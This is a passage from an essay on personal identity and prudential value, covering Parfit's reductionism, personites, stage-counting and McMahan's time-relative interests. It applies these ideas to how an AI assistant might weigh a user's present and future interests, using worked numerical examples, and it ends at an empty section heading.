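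The plain sum is also a problem when an AI counts preferences. In a note to the 1973 paper, Parfit says that the Complex View seems to support measuring someone's welfare by the quality of their experiences or by the fulfilment of their various particular desires. But counting desires one by one implies that the addictive injection makes someone better off, and Parfit later avoided this by counting only global preferences. If a life has little unity, it is hard to see why preferences about the whole of it should override the rest.

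### The separateness of persons

A prudent person accepts a loss at one time in life whenever it brings a larger gain at another, and utilitarians treat losses and gains to different people in much the same way. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The objection draws on the intuition that only a gain to the same person can compensate someone for a loss. David Gauthier similarly objected that to maximise benefits for mankind is to suppose that mankind is a "super-person".

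Parfit replies that utilitarians may disregard the boundaries between lives because they think each person is less unified than we assume, not because they merge everyone into one person. Most people believe that a nation is nothing more than its people in their relations to one another, and utilitarians may believe something similar about persons.

Parfit also distinguishes compensating for a burden from outweighing it. He agrees that a benefit to Ben can't compensate Alice, but it might outweigh her burden by being large enough to justify leaving her with it. Critics who allow outweighing within a life but never between lives give the boundary between lives enormous importance. Parfit finds this easier to accept if lives are divided like the squares on a chessboard than if they are divided like countries. He doesn't claim that this is a complete defence of utilitarianism. For an AI that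 serves a household, the dispute affects whether a large gain for Ben can ever justify a loss for Alice.

### Does the unity of a life fade?

Steuwer accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that reductionism is true and that identity is not what matters, but he denies that this changes morality. He first disputes the premise that the relations uniting a life weaken over time. He grants that connectedness weakens but argues that continuity does not, so Alice at eighty is still fully continuous with Alice at thirty. If continuity is the main part of what matters, her whole life remains the unit of moral concern.

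Steuwer argues against measuring degrees of continuity by a chain's weakest link. The argument compares St Paul, whose life changed sharply once, on the road to Damascus, with someone who keeps changing direction and ends up equally far from where they began. Suppose St Paul kept 55 per cent of his links through his conversion and nearly all of them at other times, while the erratic person went through five upheavals and kept 70 per cent each time. Measuring by the weakest link makes the erratic life more continuous. That seems wrong, because St Paul's life has a clear story with one interruption.

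A defender of Parfit could multiply the links instead. The erratic life then scores 0.7 to the fifth power, or 0.17, and St Paul's life scores a little under 0.55, which puts them in the more plausible order. But this score would also fall over any long and uneventful life, and it behaves much like connectedness. Continuity was supposed to explain how a person's old age relates to their childhood even when few direct links remain. Steuwer's reading fits that purpose better, so the case for stages has to rest on connectedness.

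### What we want to keep and whom we should care about

According to Steuwer, Parfit thinks connectedness matters because we don't want to lose our memories, don't want our aims to fluctuate constantly, and have traits we would hate to lose. Steuwer agrees that we want these things, but he thinks "what matters" is ambiguous. It can mean what we want to keep or what gives us reason to care specially about a future person. For example, Alice may dread losing her memories and still care just as much about the woman who will have lost them.

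Steuwer's main example is Alzheimer's disease before the late stage, when even continuity may break. (Jeff McMahan thinks we can have reason for concern even then.) Suppose you learn that you will develop the disease and that someone will afterwards torture you. If connectedness were the basis of concern, this should trouble you less than learning that you would be tortured while healthy, and should seem more like news about a stranger. Steuwer can't see why you should feel any less horror. He compares this to how parents badly want their children to be successful and happy, but still care about them if they aren't.

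The example is persuasive about pain. Parfit's defenders can answer that our horror may come from the Simple View, which most of us hold without noticing. But Adams (1989) argues in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* that either side can explain away the other's intuitions this way, which is a good reason not to rely on this kind of answer. Defenders do better to say that continuity and connectedness both count. Continuity might justify protecting the patient from torture however much she has changed, while connectedness affects how much weight her other interests get now. Parfit (1982) says it is "too strong" to claim that the Complex View leaves us no ground for caring about our own future.

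Steuwer's other examples pose a harder problem for discounting by connectedness. A young woman from a working-class family is deciding whether to go to university, which she foresees would change her a great deal. Suppose university would make her later life worth 10 and leave her with 60 per cent of her present links, while staying at home would make it worth 7 and leave her with 90 per cent. Multiplying each benefit by the share of links that remain gives 6 for university and 6.3 for home, so an AI that discounted this way would advise her to stay at home. Worse, it would discount the benefits of becoming a better person because she would have changed.

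The philosopher David Shoemaker replies that people who improve themselves remain strongly linked to their past by the intention to improve. Steuwer answers that some improvements are unintended. Someone may have a child for other reasons, while foreseeing that parenthood will make them more responsible. They may already wish to be more responsible, and that wish would survive the change, but many of their other links would weaken. A defender of the view would have to explain why a wish about one's own character should count for more than other links. Steuwer argues that our approval of the wish isn't enough, because people also identify with past selves they are ashamed of.

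Even if all of this is right, it establishes whose welfare an AI should care about but not whose instructions it should follow, so it wouldn't settle what to do about Alice's fast-food order.

### Separate lives and the value of persons

Parfit also wrote that after he came to believe in reductionism, "other people are closer". This could mean that the relations holding a life together also hold, to some extent, between lives, since friends share beliefs, values and habits. Steuwer disputes this by examining which links Relation R requires. He argues that strong connectedness needs some first-person links, as when a person remembers an experience from within or acts directly on their own earlier intention. Steuwer might remember hearing Parfit lecture, but that is very different from remembering giving the lecture from where Parfit stood. Outside science fiction, separate people don't share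 these first-person links, so on his view Alice's flatmate doesn't become partly Alice by liking the same food.

Parfit had already considered a similar objection in 1973, and his answer doesn't need any such links between people. If we stop believing that persons have a special property that animals lack, the boundary between persons and animals becomes less deep, because we have removed one supposed difference. This is true even though we haven't discovered that persons are more like animals than we thought in any particular respect. He thinks the same is true of the boundary between Alice and her flatmate.

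The argument then depends on the premise that a less deep fact is less important. Mark Johnston argued that if things matter only when their components do, then nothing in a purely physical world could matter, because particles by themselves don't matter. Steuwer's counterexample is the Mona Lisa, which consists of a poplar panel and pigments bound in oil. Parfit replied that some cases are different because they only raise a question about words. Once we know which of a patient's functions have stopped, it shouldn't matter morally whether the word "dead" applies, and he thinks questions about personal identity are verbal in the same way. Steuwer objects that this would be true only if persons weren't real. If a person consists of mental and physical events as a statue consists of clay, then persons are real and can matter. Being able to describe a life without mentioning a person doesn't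 prove that there is no person.

Adams attacks the same premise more directly. He argues that most of us care about people because we love them, and never inferred their importance from a theory of what identity consists in. He cites Susan Wolf, who says that Parfit convinced her of reductionism but that she cares about persons no less. Adams also uses Parfit's comparison of persons with nations against him. Hardly anyone believes that a nation is anything more than its people and institutions, yet most of us think that nations can be guilty and can receive compensation. Parfit's own premises therefore allow someone to accept reductionism and still treat whole lives as important.

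Another reason to count whole lives is what they make possible. John Broome suggested that the world would be no worse if two unconnected people had lived the two halves of someone's life. Steuwer replies that desires and projects take time to fulfil, so no single time-slice of a life ever achieves anything. Korsgaard and Brink make a related argument based on what acting requires. Adams adds that someone who treats their whole life as a project can marry, spend twenty years on a scholarly work or take out a thirty-year mortgage. Wolf asks why a parent who loves a child greatly, but the future adult only a little, would ever make the child less happy for the adult's sake. Parfit answered that the good effects of a concern show only that we have reason to have it, not that the concern itself is rational. Steuwer's argument works better against time-slices than against longer stages, since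 ten years is enough for most of what people set out to do, though not for paying off a thirty-year mortgage or bringing up a child.

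## Whether a stage can have preferences, and how many stages there are

Any rule that counts what each stage of Alice wants assumes that a stage can want things. This is doubtful for the shortest stages, called time-slices, because choosing a dinner takes at least a few seconds and a time-slice doesn't last that long. Alice's whole life may be too long, because it contains both a wish for fast food and a wish never to eat it. *Prudence and Perdurance*, which defends the view that people have temporal parts, argues from these two points that neither a time-slice nor a whole person has reasons to act. It attributes those reasons to agent-stages, which are short-lived clusters of time-slices that last long enough to deliberate.

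Both points are open to question. Stage theorists, who identify people with momentary parts, can say that an instant of Alice is deliberating if it is related in the right way to the instants around it. *Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* gives the example of Andrew, who counts as thinking about Vienna at an instant because of how that instant is related to others. A whole life may contain conflicting desires, but people also have conflicting desires at a single moment and still manage to act. Alice's whole life doesn't come with a ranking of her options, so an AI acting for the whole of her would have to construct one.

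Agent-stages are more useful for describing who gives an instruction. Their length would vary with the decision, perhaps a minute for choosing dinner and several months for changing careers. But if agent-stages are the things that have reasons to act, it is unclear why one should do anything for the others. The paper's example is Jeremy, who at thirteen doesn't care what happens to him at eighty-nine. The paper argues that a stage's desires can still give it some reason to promote the well-being of every later stage, an ambitious claim because many thirteen-year-olds are like Jeremy.

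### A year of someone's life as an agent

Dietz (2018), in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, considers longer parts, such as a person from their twentieth birthday to their twenty-first. Someone who appeared from nowhere with your body and mind as they were five years ago, lived through five years exactly like yours, and then vanished would clearly be an agent. The corresponding part of you is the same in itself, so it seems it should be an agent too. Dietz adds that if you travelled back in time and met your past self, you could play a two-player card game together.

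Dietz also describes problems with this view. Suppose you give something up this year for a larger reward in five years. You will be there for the reward, but the part of you that ends in December won't, so that part seems to have less reason to make the sacrifice. The philosopher Eric Olson points out that you can't tell whether you are the part or the whole, since everything seems the same to both. If they ought to do different things, you can't know what you ought to do.

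Dietz thinks these problems can be overcome. If psychological links matter and identity doesn't, as Parfit held, then the part and the whole have the same links to your future and so the same reasons. Dietz also sees an advantage in letting their reasons differ. People who give in to temptation, for example by skipping the dentist, may be identifying with a short-lived part of themselves, which correctly sees that the sacrifice isn't worth its while.

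### Planning for ten years

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard (1989) replies to Parfit on practical rather than metaphysical grounds. She asks what makes you one person even now, while you are reading, tapping your foot and feeling thirsty. She answers that you have to act, and you have only one body to act with. If the two halves of your brain disagreed and each tried to move your limbs in its own way, you couldn't act effectively. When you deliberate, you also regard yourself as something over and above your desires that chooses among them, rather than waiting to see which one moves you.

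Korsgaard extends this to a whole life. Careers, friendships and families take years, and even keeping up healthy habits presupposes that one will be around later. She reverses the usual view that we lead one life because we are one person: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Parfit compared a person with a nation, but Korsgaard prefers the comparison with a state, which citizens create by adopting a way of settling conflicts and planning together.

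Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, objects to asking whether each part of a life is compensated for what it gives up. Time-slices don't last long enough to act or to receive anything in return. Longer parts do, but it is hard to say how long a part should be, and the parts overlap, so every moment belongs to indefinitely many of them. That leaves no definite subject to ask the question about. Brink compares the parts of a life to the strands of a rope, which we can pick out even though the rope is the obvious thing to talk about.

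Suppose Alice, at thirty, begins a ten-year plan to become a doctor. She loses 2 points of satisfaction in each of the first nine years and gains 30 in the tenth, for a net gain of 12. In year four she is tired and asks her assistant whether to carry on. If we count every run of whole years within the decade as a stage, 28 stages include year four, and only 4 of those reach year ten. If each stage voted by its own total, the plan would lose by 24 votes to 4.

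This supports Brink's complaint, because whether Alice gets anything back for year four depends on which run we ask about, and nothing in year four favours one run over another. Korsgaard would object to holding the vote at all, because it assumes that Alice's year-four stage has interests we could describe without mentioning year ten. In year four Alice is revising for an anatomy exam, and nobody does that for the sake of year four. To be someone who is becoming a doctor, she has to identify with her future. If the assistant asked her what she wants, and not just how she feels, she might well say she wants to qualify.

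Both arguments are less successful at showing that the right unit is a whole life. The plan unites ten years of Alice's life, but gives no reason to include Alice at eight or at eighty. Brink replies that people also aim to be certain sorts of people and to lead certain sorts of lives, which is true of some people more than others. Brink also observes that the parts of a life have to cooperate. Dietz draws nearly the opposite conclusion from this observation, since cooperating is something agents do.

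These arguments also don't tell the assistant what to do if, in year four, Alice no longer wants to be a doctor. On Korsgaard's view, Alice's unity comes from how she chooses, so it matters how she came to change. People who change themselves remain the same agent however different they become, but changes that come wholly from outside can break the continuity. If Alice thinks it over and decides against medicine, she is still one agent, but that would be less clear if the assistant had worn down her ambition.

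Brink suggests that the present self can represent the whole person, as officials represent a nation whose people are spread over a territory. This fits the assistant's position fairly well, since only present Alice can give it instructions. But representatives sometimes fail the people they represent, and the assistant would still need some view of what is good for Alice at other times.

### The personite problem

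Brink treats overlap as a reason not to count the parts of a life separately. Olson and Mark Johnston argue that people who believe in such parts may have to count them anyway. Johnston calls them personites. A personite is a continuous part of a person's life that lasts for some time but is shorter than the whole, such as Alice from her birth until last Tuesday. Kaiserman sets out Johnston's argument as follows:

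1. Every possible person has moral status, so that their interests count.
2. If two things are exactly alike in themselves, leaving aside their relations to other things, then either both have moral status or neither does.
3. For every personite, there could be a person exactly like it. Someone could come into existence fully formed, as Athena did from the head of Zeus, and could die at any time.
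4. So every personite has moral status.

If this is right, a lot of ordinary behaviour is wrong. Suppose you spend three miserable months learning Hungarian so that you will enjoy a trip to Hungary. Some of your personites exist throughout the lessons but end before the trip, so they suffer without any benefit. Punishment raises a similar problem. *The existence of personites* (Eklund, 2019) quotes Johnston's claim that "Punishment is always collective punishment", because a court that sends someone to prison also imprisons personites that began after the crime.

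Eklund argues that even if your personites agree to the lessons because they share your mind, this wouldn't help with punishment, or with cases where the benefit comes first. If you live recklessly in your youth, knowing that it will make you ill later, some personites begin after the fun is over. They get only the ailments and never agreed to anything.

Kaiserman thinks stage theorists can reject premise 3. Personites last for some time, so none could be exactly like a momentary person. Stage theorists can regard a series of momentary parts much as they regard the combination of Kaiserman and Mick Jagger. Each exists and has parts that matter, but neither is itself something to be concerned about.

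Noonan (2022), in *The Personite Problem and the Stage-Theoretic Reply*, constructs a version of the problem for stage theorists. Suppose that, between the lessons and the trip, surgeons will move your brain into a new body and dispose of the old one. On stage theory, you and the human animal in your chair are now the same thing. Yet it is true that you will enjoy Hungary and false that this animal will. So something with moral status will suffer and never benefit. Stage theorists can avoid this conclusion by holding that whether the words "has moral status" apply to a thing depends on how we refer to it. But then their opponents can do the same and reject premise 2, so stage theory has no advantage.

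Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, argues that premise 2 relies on a principle that proves too much. Tibbles is a cat with a tail, and everything in Tibbles except the tail is exactly like some possible tailless cat. If being a cat depended only on what a thing is like in itself, that part of Tibbles would be a second cat, and leaving out a whisker or a paw would give more. Kowalczyk suggests that something exactly like a cat is also a cat unless it is part of a larger one, though Kowalczyk isn't sure this is exactly the right restriction, and that moral status works in a similar way. Johnston finds it strange that a thing's moral status could depend on what happens outside it, such as whether Alice lives past Tuesday, but the Tibbles example makes this seem less strange.

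Under the restriction, a part can still have moral status for some other reason. Johnston imagines onion-like creatures with twenty-one layers, each with its own conscious life, and each layer would surely count. This reply seems the most useful one for someone designing an AI. The AI would have no reason to count January Alice separately merely because she exists, but it might have one if she wants something different from May Alice.

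Other philosophers accept that personites have moral status but deny that the results are disastrous. Kowalczyk argues that much of common-sense ethics would survive. Longenecker, in *Is Consequentialist Perdurantism in Moral Trouble?*, points out that some personites begin to exist only once the person is in Hungary, and they enjoy speaking the language without having had to learn it. If only the balance of good and bad consequences matters, their gains can outweigh the losses of the personites that existed only during the lessons.

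Montminy and Russo (2024), in *On the Moral Problems Raised by the Existence of Personites*, argue instead that the personites who took the lessons are compensated. You will enjoy Hungary because a later time-slice of you will enjoy it. They apply a similar rule to personites, so a personite will enjoy Hungary if a later time-slice with the right psychological links to it does, even if the personite has ended by then. They add that this fulfills the personite's own wish.

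Noonan (2025), in *The personite problem remains*, calls this ad hoc, because it changes how we interpret claims about the future just where those claims cause trouble. He also doubts that every personite has the necessary wish. If he makes his seven-year-old daughter do her homework, a personite that ends on her eighth birthday may have no wish for a good job at twenty-one. An overweight dog on a diet is even less likely to wish for better health in the future. The dog is a serious problem for the appeal to wishes, but hardly anyone thinks the diet wrongs a short-lived part of the dog, and that may be a reason to doubt that such parts count at all.

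Soriani and Tullio (2026), in *More Temporal Properties, More Temporal Problems*, worry instead that Montminy and Russo's account could count a punishment twice. Suppose Mark commits a crime and then splits into two people, who fuse after one has served five years in prison and the other has stayed free. The account seems to give two separate grounds for holding that the resulting person has served five years, one running directly through the prisoner and one through the man who stayed free. Requiring strong connectedness as well as continuity would remove the extra ground, but it would also stop some short-lived personites from being compensated for their Hungarian lessons. This objection seems weaker than Noonan's, since there can be two explanations of why Mark has served five years without his having served ten.

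### Counting overlapping stages

An AI that scored every overlapping stage separately would have strange priorities. An eighty-year life contains 3,240 stages, including the whole life, if each stage begins at birth or on a birthday and ends on a later birthday. If stages could begin and end in any month, it would contain 461,280. In the yearly count, year k of the life belongs to k × (81 − k) stages, so the first year belongs to 80 stages and the fortieth to 1,640. If the AI added up the satisfaction of every stage, a toothache in the fortieth year would count more than twenty times as much as the same pain in the first.

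People who live longer would also count for more. Someone's thirtieth year belongs to 1,530 stages if they live to eighty, but 330 if they die at forty, so the AI would give over four times as much weight to relieving the longer-lived person's pain that year. Johnston raises this problem for consequentialists who count personites. He adds that if time is continuous, every benefit goes to infinitely many personites, and it becomes unclear how anyone could do more good than they already have.

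The obvious solution is to count each hour of satisfaction once, however many stages share it. Noonan mentions the idea of treating suffering like mass. A clay statue and its clay don't together weigh twice as much as the statue. Longenecker's version puts a person and the personites present at a given time into one set, and gives the set a single score for each second, based on the average well-being of its members. If the average is 4 for half of a second and 5 for the other half, the score is 4.5. Using milliseconds instead would multiply every total by a thousand but leave the ranking of options unchanged.

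Eklund has doubts about this, because it isn't clear when two subjects share one pain and when they have two that coincide. Even if we ban double counting, we still have to decide whether to count the interests of the person or of the personites. An AI that only adds up satisfaction can ignore that choice, but one that also weighs fairness between stages, or gives them votes or vetoes, has to know which stages there are.

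A designer could divide each life into stages that don't overlap and weight each stage by its length. Then the number of stages doesn't matter by itself, since twelve one-month stages together count as much as a single one-year stage. But the result can still depend on where the divisions fall. The table uses priority weighting to compare two twenty-year lives. Each stage's score is its length in five-year periods multiplied by the square root of its average satisfaction.

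| Satisfaction in each five-year period | One division, at ten years | Two divisions, at five and fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 1, 9, 1 | 8.94 | 8.47 |
| 4.8, 4.8, 4.8, 4.8 | 8.76 | 8.76 |

The uneven life does better with one division and worse with two, because dividing at ten years puts a good period and a bad one into each stage, which average out. Calendar decades would be simple to use but have no moral importance. Dividing a life where the person changes would be better, if they change suddenly enough.

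Most people change gradually. David Lewis imagined Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and changes completely every 137 years. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* explains that if two stages belong to the same person only when they are within 137 years of each other, every 137-year stretch of his life is a different person. At his 300th birthday party, many overlapping people therefore share his body. If he eats the cake, he gains 10 that evening and loses 20 to indigestion in the morning. Some of these people end before morning and would only gain, while others begin after the cake is eaten and would only lose, so no choice suits everyone. An AI that counted each hour once would get −10 and refuse him the cake. But if it wanted to be fair to Methuselah's successive selves, it would have no natural place to divide them.

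Weighting by length would still let Alice's fifty-year wish to publish her novel outweigh her later wish to burn it. That seems right if she kept reconsidering the earlier wish, but less right if she never thought about it again. Time asleep raises a similar problem. The designer could count only waking hours, or only the times when the wish was on her mind, but would have to defend that choice too.

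A system can also double count preferences without anyone thinking about personites. Suppose an assistant keeps three profiles of Alice, based on her choices this week, over the past year, and over the past ten years, and weights them equally. This week's choices appear in all three profiles, so they get about 34 per cent of the total weight, compared with 0.2 per cent if each of the 520 weeks counted equally. There may be good reasons to favour recent choices, but the designer should choose how much to favour them rather than let it follow from the number of overlapping profiles.

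### Someone who will split in two

On Lewis's account of the division case, the two people who wake after the operation both existed before it. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* shows what this implies if we count the happiness of people rather than of stages. Six diners share a pie. One slice gives a diner 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. One diner then says they will split into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's view, a hundred people already share that diner's body. If they get the whole pie, the other five diners lose 160 units in total, but the hundred gain 31 each, or 3,100 altogether. Maximizing average enjoyment also favors giving them the pie, since the average across the 105 people rises from 32 to 60.

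If Alice is going to split into only two, the effect is smaller. If one slice moves from Ben's plate to hers, he loses 32 and her two occupants gain 16 each, so an AI that maximises the total would be indifferent. With three occupants, it would take Ben's slice. All the enjoyment would come before the operation, so the advice doesn't depend on what happens to her successors afterwards.

This seems absurd. Counting each hour of satisfaction once avoids the problem, because only one stage of Alice is eating the pie. Lewis could avoid it too, because, as *Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* explains, he held that we sometimes count by a weaker relation than identity. People who share a stage at dinner count as one person then, so there are six diners. An assistant that counted this way would give Alice one share of tonight's pie and one vote on the household's plans. If those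 plans included housing for next year, the assistant would have to provide for two of her.

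## Interests that weaken as a person changes

An AI can take account of how Alice changes without dividing her life into stages. It could start from Alice as she is now and give less weight to the parts of her future that she is more weakly linked to. Because present Alice would be the only subject, the AI wouldn't have to draw boundaries between stages or avoid counting overlapping ones twice.

In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, Jeff McMahan (2023) defends a view of this kind, which he developed partly to explain how bad death is at different ages. On his account, the strength of Alice's interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be and how strongly the "prudential unity relations" connect her now to herself at that time. These are the relations that make it rational to care about a future person in the special way we care about ourselves. An interest here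 means a stake in something, so Alice can have an interest in her pension without ever thinking about it.

McMahan says only that the strength of an interest is a function of these two things. The simplest such function is a product:

Strength of present interest = size of the benefit × strength of the relation

Suppose Alice can have a benefit of 10 next year, when the relation between her present and future selves will be 0.9, or a benefit of 20 in thirty years, when it will be 0.3. Multiplying each benefit by the relation gives her a present interest of 9 in the first and 6 in the second, so an AI that served her present interests would choose the smaller, earlier benefit. On the rival life-comparative account, which leaves the relation out, Alice has an interest in whatever makes her whole life best, which here is the benefit of 20.

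McMahan counts three prudential unity relations:

- Psychological connections, the direct links that Parfit called connectedness.
- Psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of those links.
- Continuity of consciousness, which holds as long as the same brain keeps its capacity for consciousness, even through periods of unconsciousness.

Parfit thought that having a perfect replica of you made as your body was destroyed would be as good as ordinary survival. But McMahan counts a psychological connection only if the earlier and later mental states are states of the same functioning brain matter, so on his view you would have no self-interested reason to care about the replica's future.

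The other difference is that McMahan adds continuity of consciousness. He thinks you would have reason to fear the torture of your body even if doctors first erased all your memories, beliefs and character while your brain stayed conscious. But he thinks this continuity alone supports much weaker concern, if any, for future benefits or for anything far off. This partly answers Steuwer's example of the Alzheimer's patient who expects to be tortured, though the torture in that case might be years away.

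McKerlie (2005), in a review of McMahan's book *The Ethics of Killing*, points out a problem with keeping identity and psychology apart in this way. For Parfit, identity consists in psychological links, so it makes sense that our concern should fade as they do. McMahan thinks a person can survive with hardly any of them, so he needs some other reason for giving them so much importance. He appeals to cases, especially one in which the only cure for a fatal disease causes total amnesia and a radical change of personality. Many people feel that the patient has only a weak interest in what happens after the cure.

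### Death at different ages

If the badness of death depends only on how much good life it takes away, the worst time to die is immediately after you begin to exist. McMahan finds this very hard to believe. His account avoids it because a fetus or newborn has almost no psychological links to the adult it would become. Some illustrative numbers show the pattern:

| Age at death | Good years lost | Average relation to those years | Life-comparative loss | Time-relative loss |
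|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 80 | 0.05 | 80 | 4 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.6 | 60 | 36 |
| 70 | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

The loss from dying rises through childhood and later falls as fewer years remain. It is unclear when it peaks. Millum (2015), in *Age and Death*, thinks five-year-olds already have most of the relevant capacities, since they understand the future, form close friendships and can be afraid of dying.

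One piece of evidence for McMahan's view is how little people do about miscarriage. Millum cites about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths in the United States in 2008, compared with 2.5 million other deaths. Many people believe that we exist from conception, yet they don't treat these losses as a disaster on that scale. Ben Bradley, who argues in *The Worst Time to Die* (2008) that death is typically worse the earlier it comes, suggests that the harm to a fetus might be huge but matter less morally. Millum replies that we usually reason in the other direction, from how bad a harm is to how much it matters, and it's hard to see why anyone would call a harm enormous but give it little weight.

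Even so, these intuitions give only limited support to discounting an adult's future. Millum notes that other theories produce the same pattern. Peter Singer, for example, holds that killing a person normally thwarts many preferences about the future, while a newborn has none. An AI that counted preferences would therefore also rank the 20-year-old's death as worse than the newborn's, without measuring anyone's connectedness. It would have no reason to discount Alice's retirement, because she has preferences about it.

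### Interests that exist now and interests that will exist later

The weak links that make early death a small loss also seem to make early injury a small one. If someone injects a fetus with a drug that will severely harm it twenty years later, the fetus has hardly any present interest in avoiding that harm. McMahan's *Paradoxes of Abortion and Prenatal Injury* (2006) begins from the difficulty that many people think a pregnant woman's interests can often justify abortion but can seldom justify injuring the fetus.

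McMahan's original answer was to count later interests as well as present ones. The injured fetus will become an adult with a strong interest in not suffering the harm. If the fetus dies, those later interests will never exist, so its death cannot frustrate them.

McKerlie objects that this makes the account much less distinctive. The discount had striking results only because it isolated the fetus from the goods and evils of its later life. Once later interests count too, the account will usually give the same results as the ordinary view that people have an interest in their whole lives going well.

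The blog post *Stacking Time Relative Interests* (2019) discusses how to combine interests that a person holds at different times. It compares a person who dies at 20 with one who dies at 40, each losing twenty equally happy years. Adding up every interest each has ever had in those years would make the 40-year-old's death much worse, simply because he has lived longer. The post suggests counting only the strongest interest a person ever has in an event.

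For most decisions about Alice, that would remove the discount. Her interest in the benefit of 20 will be strongest when she receives it, because the relation will then be 1. So the AI would compare 20 with 10 and choose the later benefit, as it would under the life-comparative account. A designer who wants the discount to affect ordinary decisions has to count only present interests, or at least give them extra weight.

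### Lives that diverge

McMahan no longer thinks that later interests explain what is wrong with most prenatal injuries. In his example, a pregnant woman takes daily saunas and ignores advice to take folic acid, and her child is born with serious spina bifida. The same child would otherwise have been born without it. The condition affects whom the child meets, what work she does, whom she marries and what she comes to value. As an adult she cares about her actual husband, children and projects, almost none of which she would have had if she had been born without the condition.

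Her actual life therefore satisfies the interests she actually has better than a life without the injury would have. She may have no self-interested reason to regret the injury, though the healthier life would have been better by any impartial measure. McMahan calls this the Divergent Lives Problem and concedes that, on his account, the mother did not act against her child's interests on balance.

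McMahan compares two women to show what his account implies. One injures her fetus for a minor benefit to herself, so that the child's lifetime well-being is 1,000 instead of 1,300. The other, also for a minor benefit, implants an embryo whose lifetime well-being will be 1,000 rather than a different embryo that would have had 1,300. On his account, there is no significant moral difference between these acts. He admits that most people think the injury is worse, and concludes that creating the less well-off child must be more seriously wrong than common sense allows.

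The life-comparative account can explain why the injury was bad, since the injury made the child's life worse. But it also implies that the death of a fetus is the greatest loss. McKerlie suggests a reply for McMahan. If a life can be better for someone than the one they prefer, perhaps time-relative interests could also be objective enough to override the adult's preference for the life she has.

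The problem also arises for adults, in a weaker form. In *Early Death and Later Suffering* (2019), McMahan imagines a woman of 60 who would have had a better life if she had gone to a different university. She is glad she didn't, because she would never have met the people she loves. If an AI had steered such a woman, Alice, towards the worse university, her gratitude at 60 wouldn't justify it, since she would probably have been grateful for the better one too. McMahan thinks harm to adults differs because it frustrates strong interests they already have, and Alice at 18 had an interest in going to the better university.

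### Objections and replies

Liao (2007), in *Time-Relative Interests and Abortion*, argues that if McMahan's account permits abortion, it also permits infanticide. McMahan accepts part of this. According to McKerlie, McMahan is prepared to say that killing an infant is not seriously wrong if we consider only the infant's own interests and moral claims, even though this conflicts with our intuitions. But he thinks killing a person is wrong because of the respect they are owed, not because of how strong their interests are. It would therefore be seriously wrong to kill someone who had one day left to live and would spend it in bed. So a low score for a person's future wouldn't by itself permit an AI to override them.

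John Broome objects that interests measured at different times can support conflicting choices. In *The Badness of Dying Early*, Broome (2019) distinguishes two readings of the account, and McMahan's reply discusses a case Broome uses against one of them. A woman is better connected at 30 to herself at 95 than she will be at 90. At 90 she will need a painful treatment to reach 95. Having the treatment seems to be in her interest at 30 but against her interest at 90, so at 30 she has reason to stop herself from refusing it later.

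McMahan first questions the case. If at 95 she remembers being 30, those memories must also have been in her brain at 90, so memory can't link her at 95 more strongly to herself at 30 than to herself at 90. But he then accepts the implication, because he thinks it can be rational to frustrate an interest you will have later.

A similar conflict can arise without any unusual illness. Suppose Alice can have 10 at age 50 or 15 at age 60, and that her relation to herself is 0.6 after ten years, 0.5 after twenty and 0.4 after thirty:

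| Alice's age when the AI decides | 10 at age 50 | 15 at age 60 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 15 × 0.4 = 6 | Wait |
| 50 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 15 × 0.6 = 9 | Take the 10 |

The AI would arrange for her to wait and then, twenty years later, undo the arrangement, though it had learned nothing new. Time alone would never reverse a choice if the relation weakened by the same percentage every year, but people don't change that regularly. McMahan can call both choices rational for the Alice who makes them, but that is less reassuring when a single assistant has to act on both.

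Millum answers an earlier example of Broome's by fixing the time at which interests are assessed. A newborn and a young adult each have a disease that will kill them in thirty years unless a doctor treats them now, and the doctor can treat only one. Present interests favour the adult, but in thirty years the younger patient will have more to lose. Millum says we should measure a death by the interests the person has when they die, so the doctor should treat the newborn, which makes the advice consistent. But if we measured every benefit by the interests people have when it arrives, the relation would always be 1 and nothing would be discounted.

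Tim Campbell's objection, which McMahan answers in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* (2019), uses three options for two newborns:

| Option | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| X | Dies at once | Lives to 80 |
| Y | Lives to 30 | Lives to 80 |
| Z | Lives to 70 | Dies at once |

The rankings of X, Y and Z form a cycle. Y seems better than X, because the first child gains thirty years and the second loses nothing. On McMahan's account, Z is better than Y, because forty more years for a 30-year-old matter more than eighty for a newborn. But X seems better than Z, because if only one child can live, it should be the one who will live longer.

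McMahan accepts the circle. If only Y and Z are available, the first child will reach 30 whatever we do and will then have a strong interest in living on, so we should choose Z. If X is available too, he may never develop that interest, and McMahan would choose Y. This explains the circle, but it is worrying in an AI, because someone could switch its decision from Z to Y just by adding an option it would never take.

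Nils Holtug argues in *Killing and the Time-relative Interest Account* (2011) that McMahan relies on an implausible "actualist" view, on which satisfying future interests matters only if those interests will in fact exist. Hilary Greaves has made a similar charge. McMahan replies that he rejects actualism because it tends to justify whatever one chooses to do. Suppose an assistant could give Alice a taste for gambling and then satisfy it. On the actualist view, either choice can look right once made, because satisfying the taste counts if the assistant creates it, and no interest goes unmet if it doesn't.

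Instead, McMahan explores an account that treats suffering and benefits differently. The reason to prevent someone's future suffering stays just as strong when their present links to it are weak, but the reason to give them a future benefit gets weaker. In one of his cases, doctors can save a fetus, but it would then have a few weeks of mild pleasure, followed by some neutral years and then months of agony. He thinks they shouldn't save it, though it has almost no present interest in avoiding the agony. In another case, the fetus would suffer moderately for a few weeks, then have some neutral years followed by many years of happiness. He suspects most people would save that one, so later benefits seem to count for something too. He prefers a version of the account on which they count, but for less.

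McKerlie complained that McMahan's earlier book didn't explain such an asymmetry. If harms in a fetus's future are a reason not to let it be born, it is odd that benefits are no reason to let it be born, especially since they can offset the harms. McMahan has since distinguished a benefit's power to give us a reason from its power to offset a harm. This describes the asymmetry more precisely but doesn't explain it. McKerlie also suspects that any good explanation would come from some other idea, leaving little role for time-relative interests.

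### Savings, health and schooling

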